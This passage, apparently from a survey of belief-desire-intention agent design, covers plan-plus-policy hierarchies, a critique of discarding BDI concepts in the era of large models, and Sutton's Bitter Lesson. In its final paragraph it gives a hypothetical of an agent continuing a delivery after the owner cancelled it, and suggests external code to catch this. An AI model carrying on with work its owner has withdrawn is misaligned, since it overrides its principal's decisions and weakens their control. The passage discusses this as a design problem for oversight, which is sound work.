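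In 2006, Simari and Parsons suggested a different division of labour. A BDI plan could specify which rooms to pass through, and a separate policy could control movement within each room. A designer would then need to solve only small decision problems. They had not yet tested the idea. It resembles the two-level policies in reinforcement learning, except that the upper level is a written plan instead of a learned policy.

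### Whether hand-built structure is still necessary

Agiollo and Omicini warn that the popularity of large models is leading developers to discard concepts such as belief, desire and intention. They call this "eliminativism", a term borrowed from Ricci and colleagues for the view that high-level concepts become unnecessary once people understand the lower-level ones. Agiollo and Omicini accept that doing without these concepts can be quicker and may do no harm in simple systems, but they object that developers lose a way to design, check and repair complex systems.

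Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into AI systems often helps at first, but that general methods overtake it as computing power grows. Some evidence on language-model agents fits this argument. Without any added store of intentions, newer models resisted pressure that had caused older ones to drift, and coding agents sometimes did worse when people added steps to their plan.

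Agiollo and Omicini are also concerned with whether people can check what an agent is committed to, and better models do not fully address this. A model that completes more deliveries may still continue one after the owner has cancelled it. A few lines of code outside the model could catch this by comparing each action with a list of current orders. The code would not need instructions for opening a storeroom or finding a route, because the trained model could still handle those tasks.
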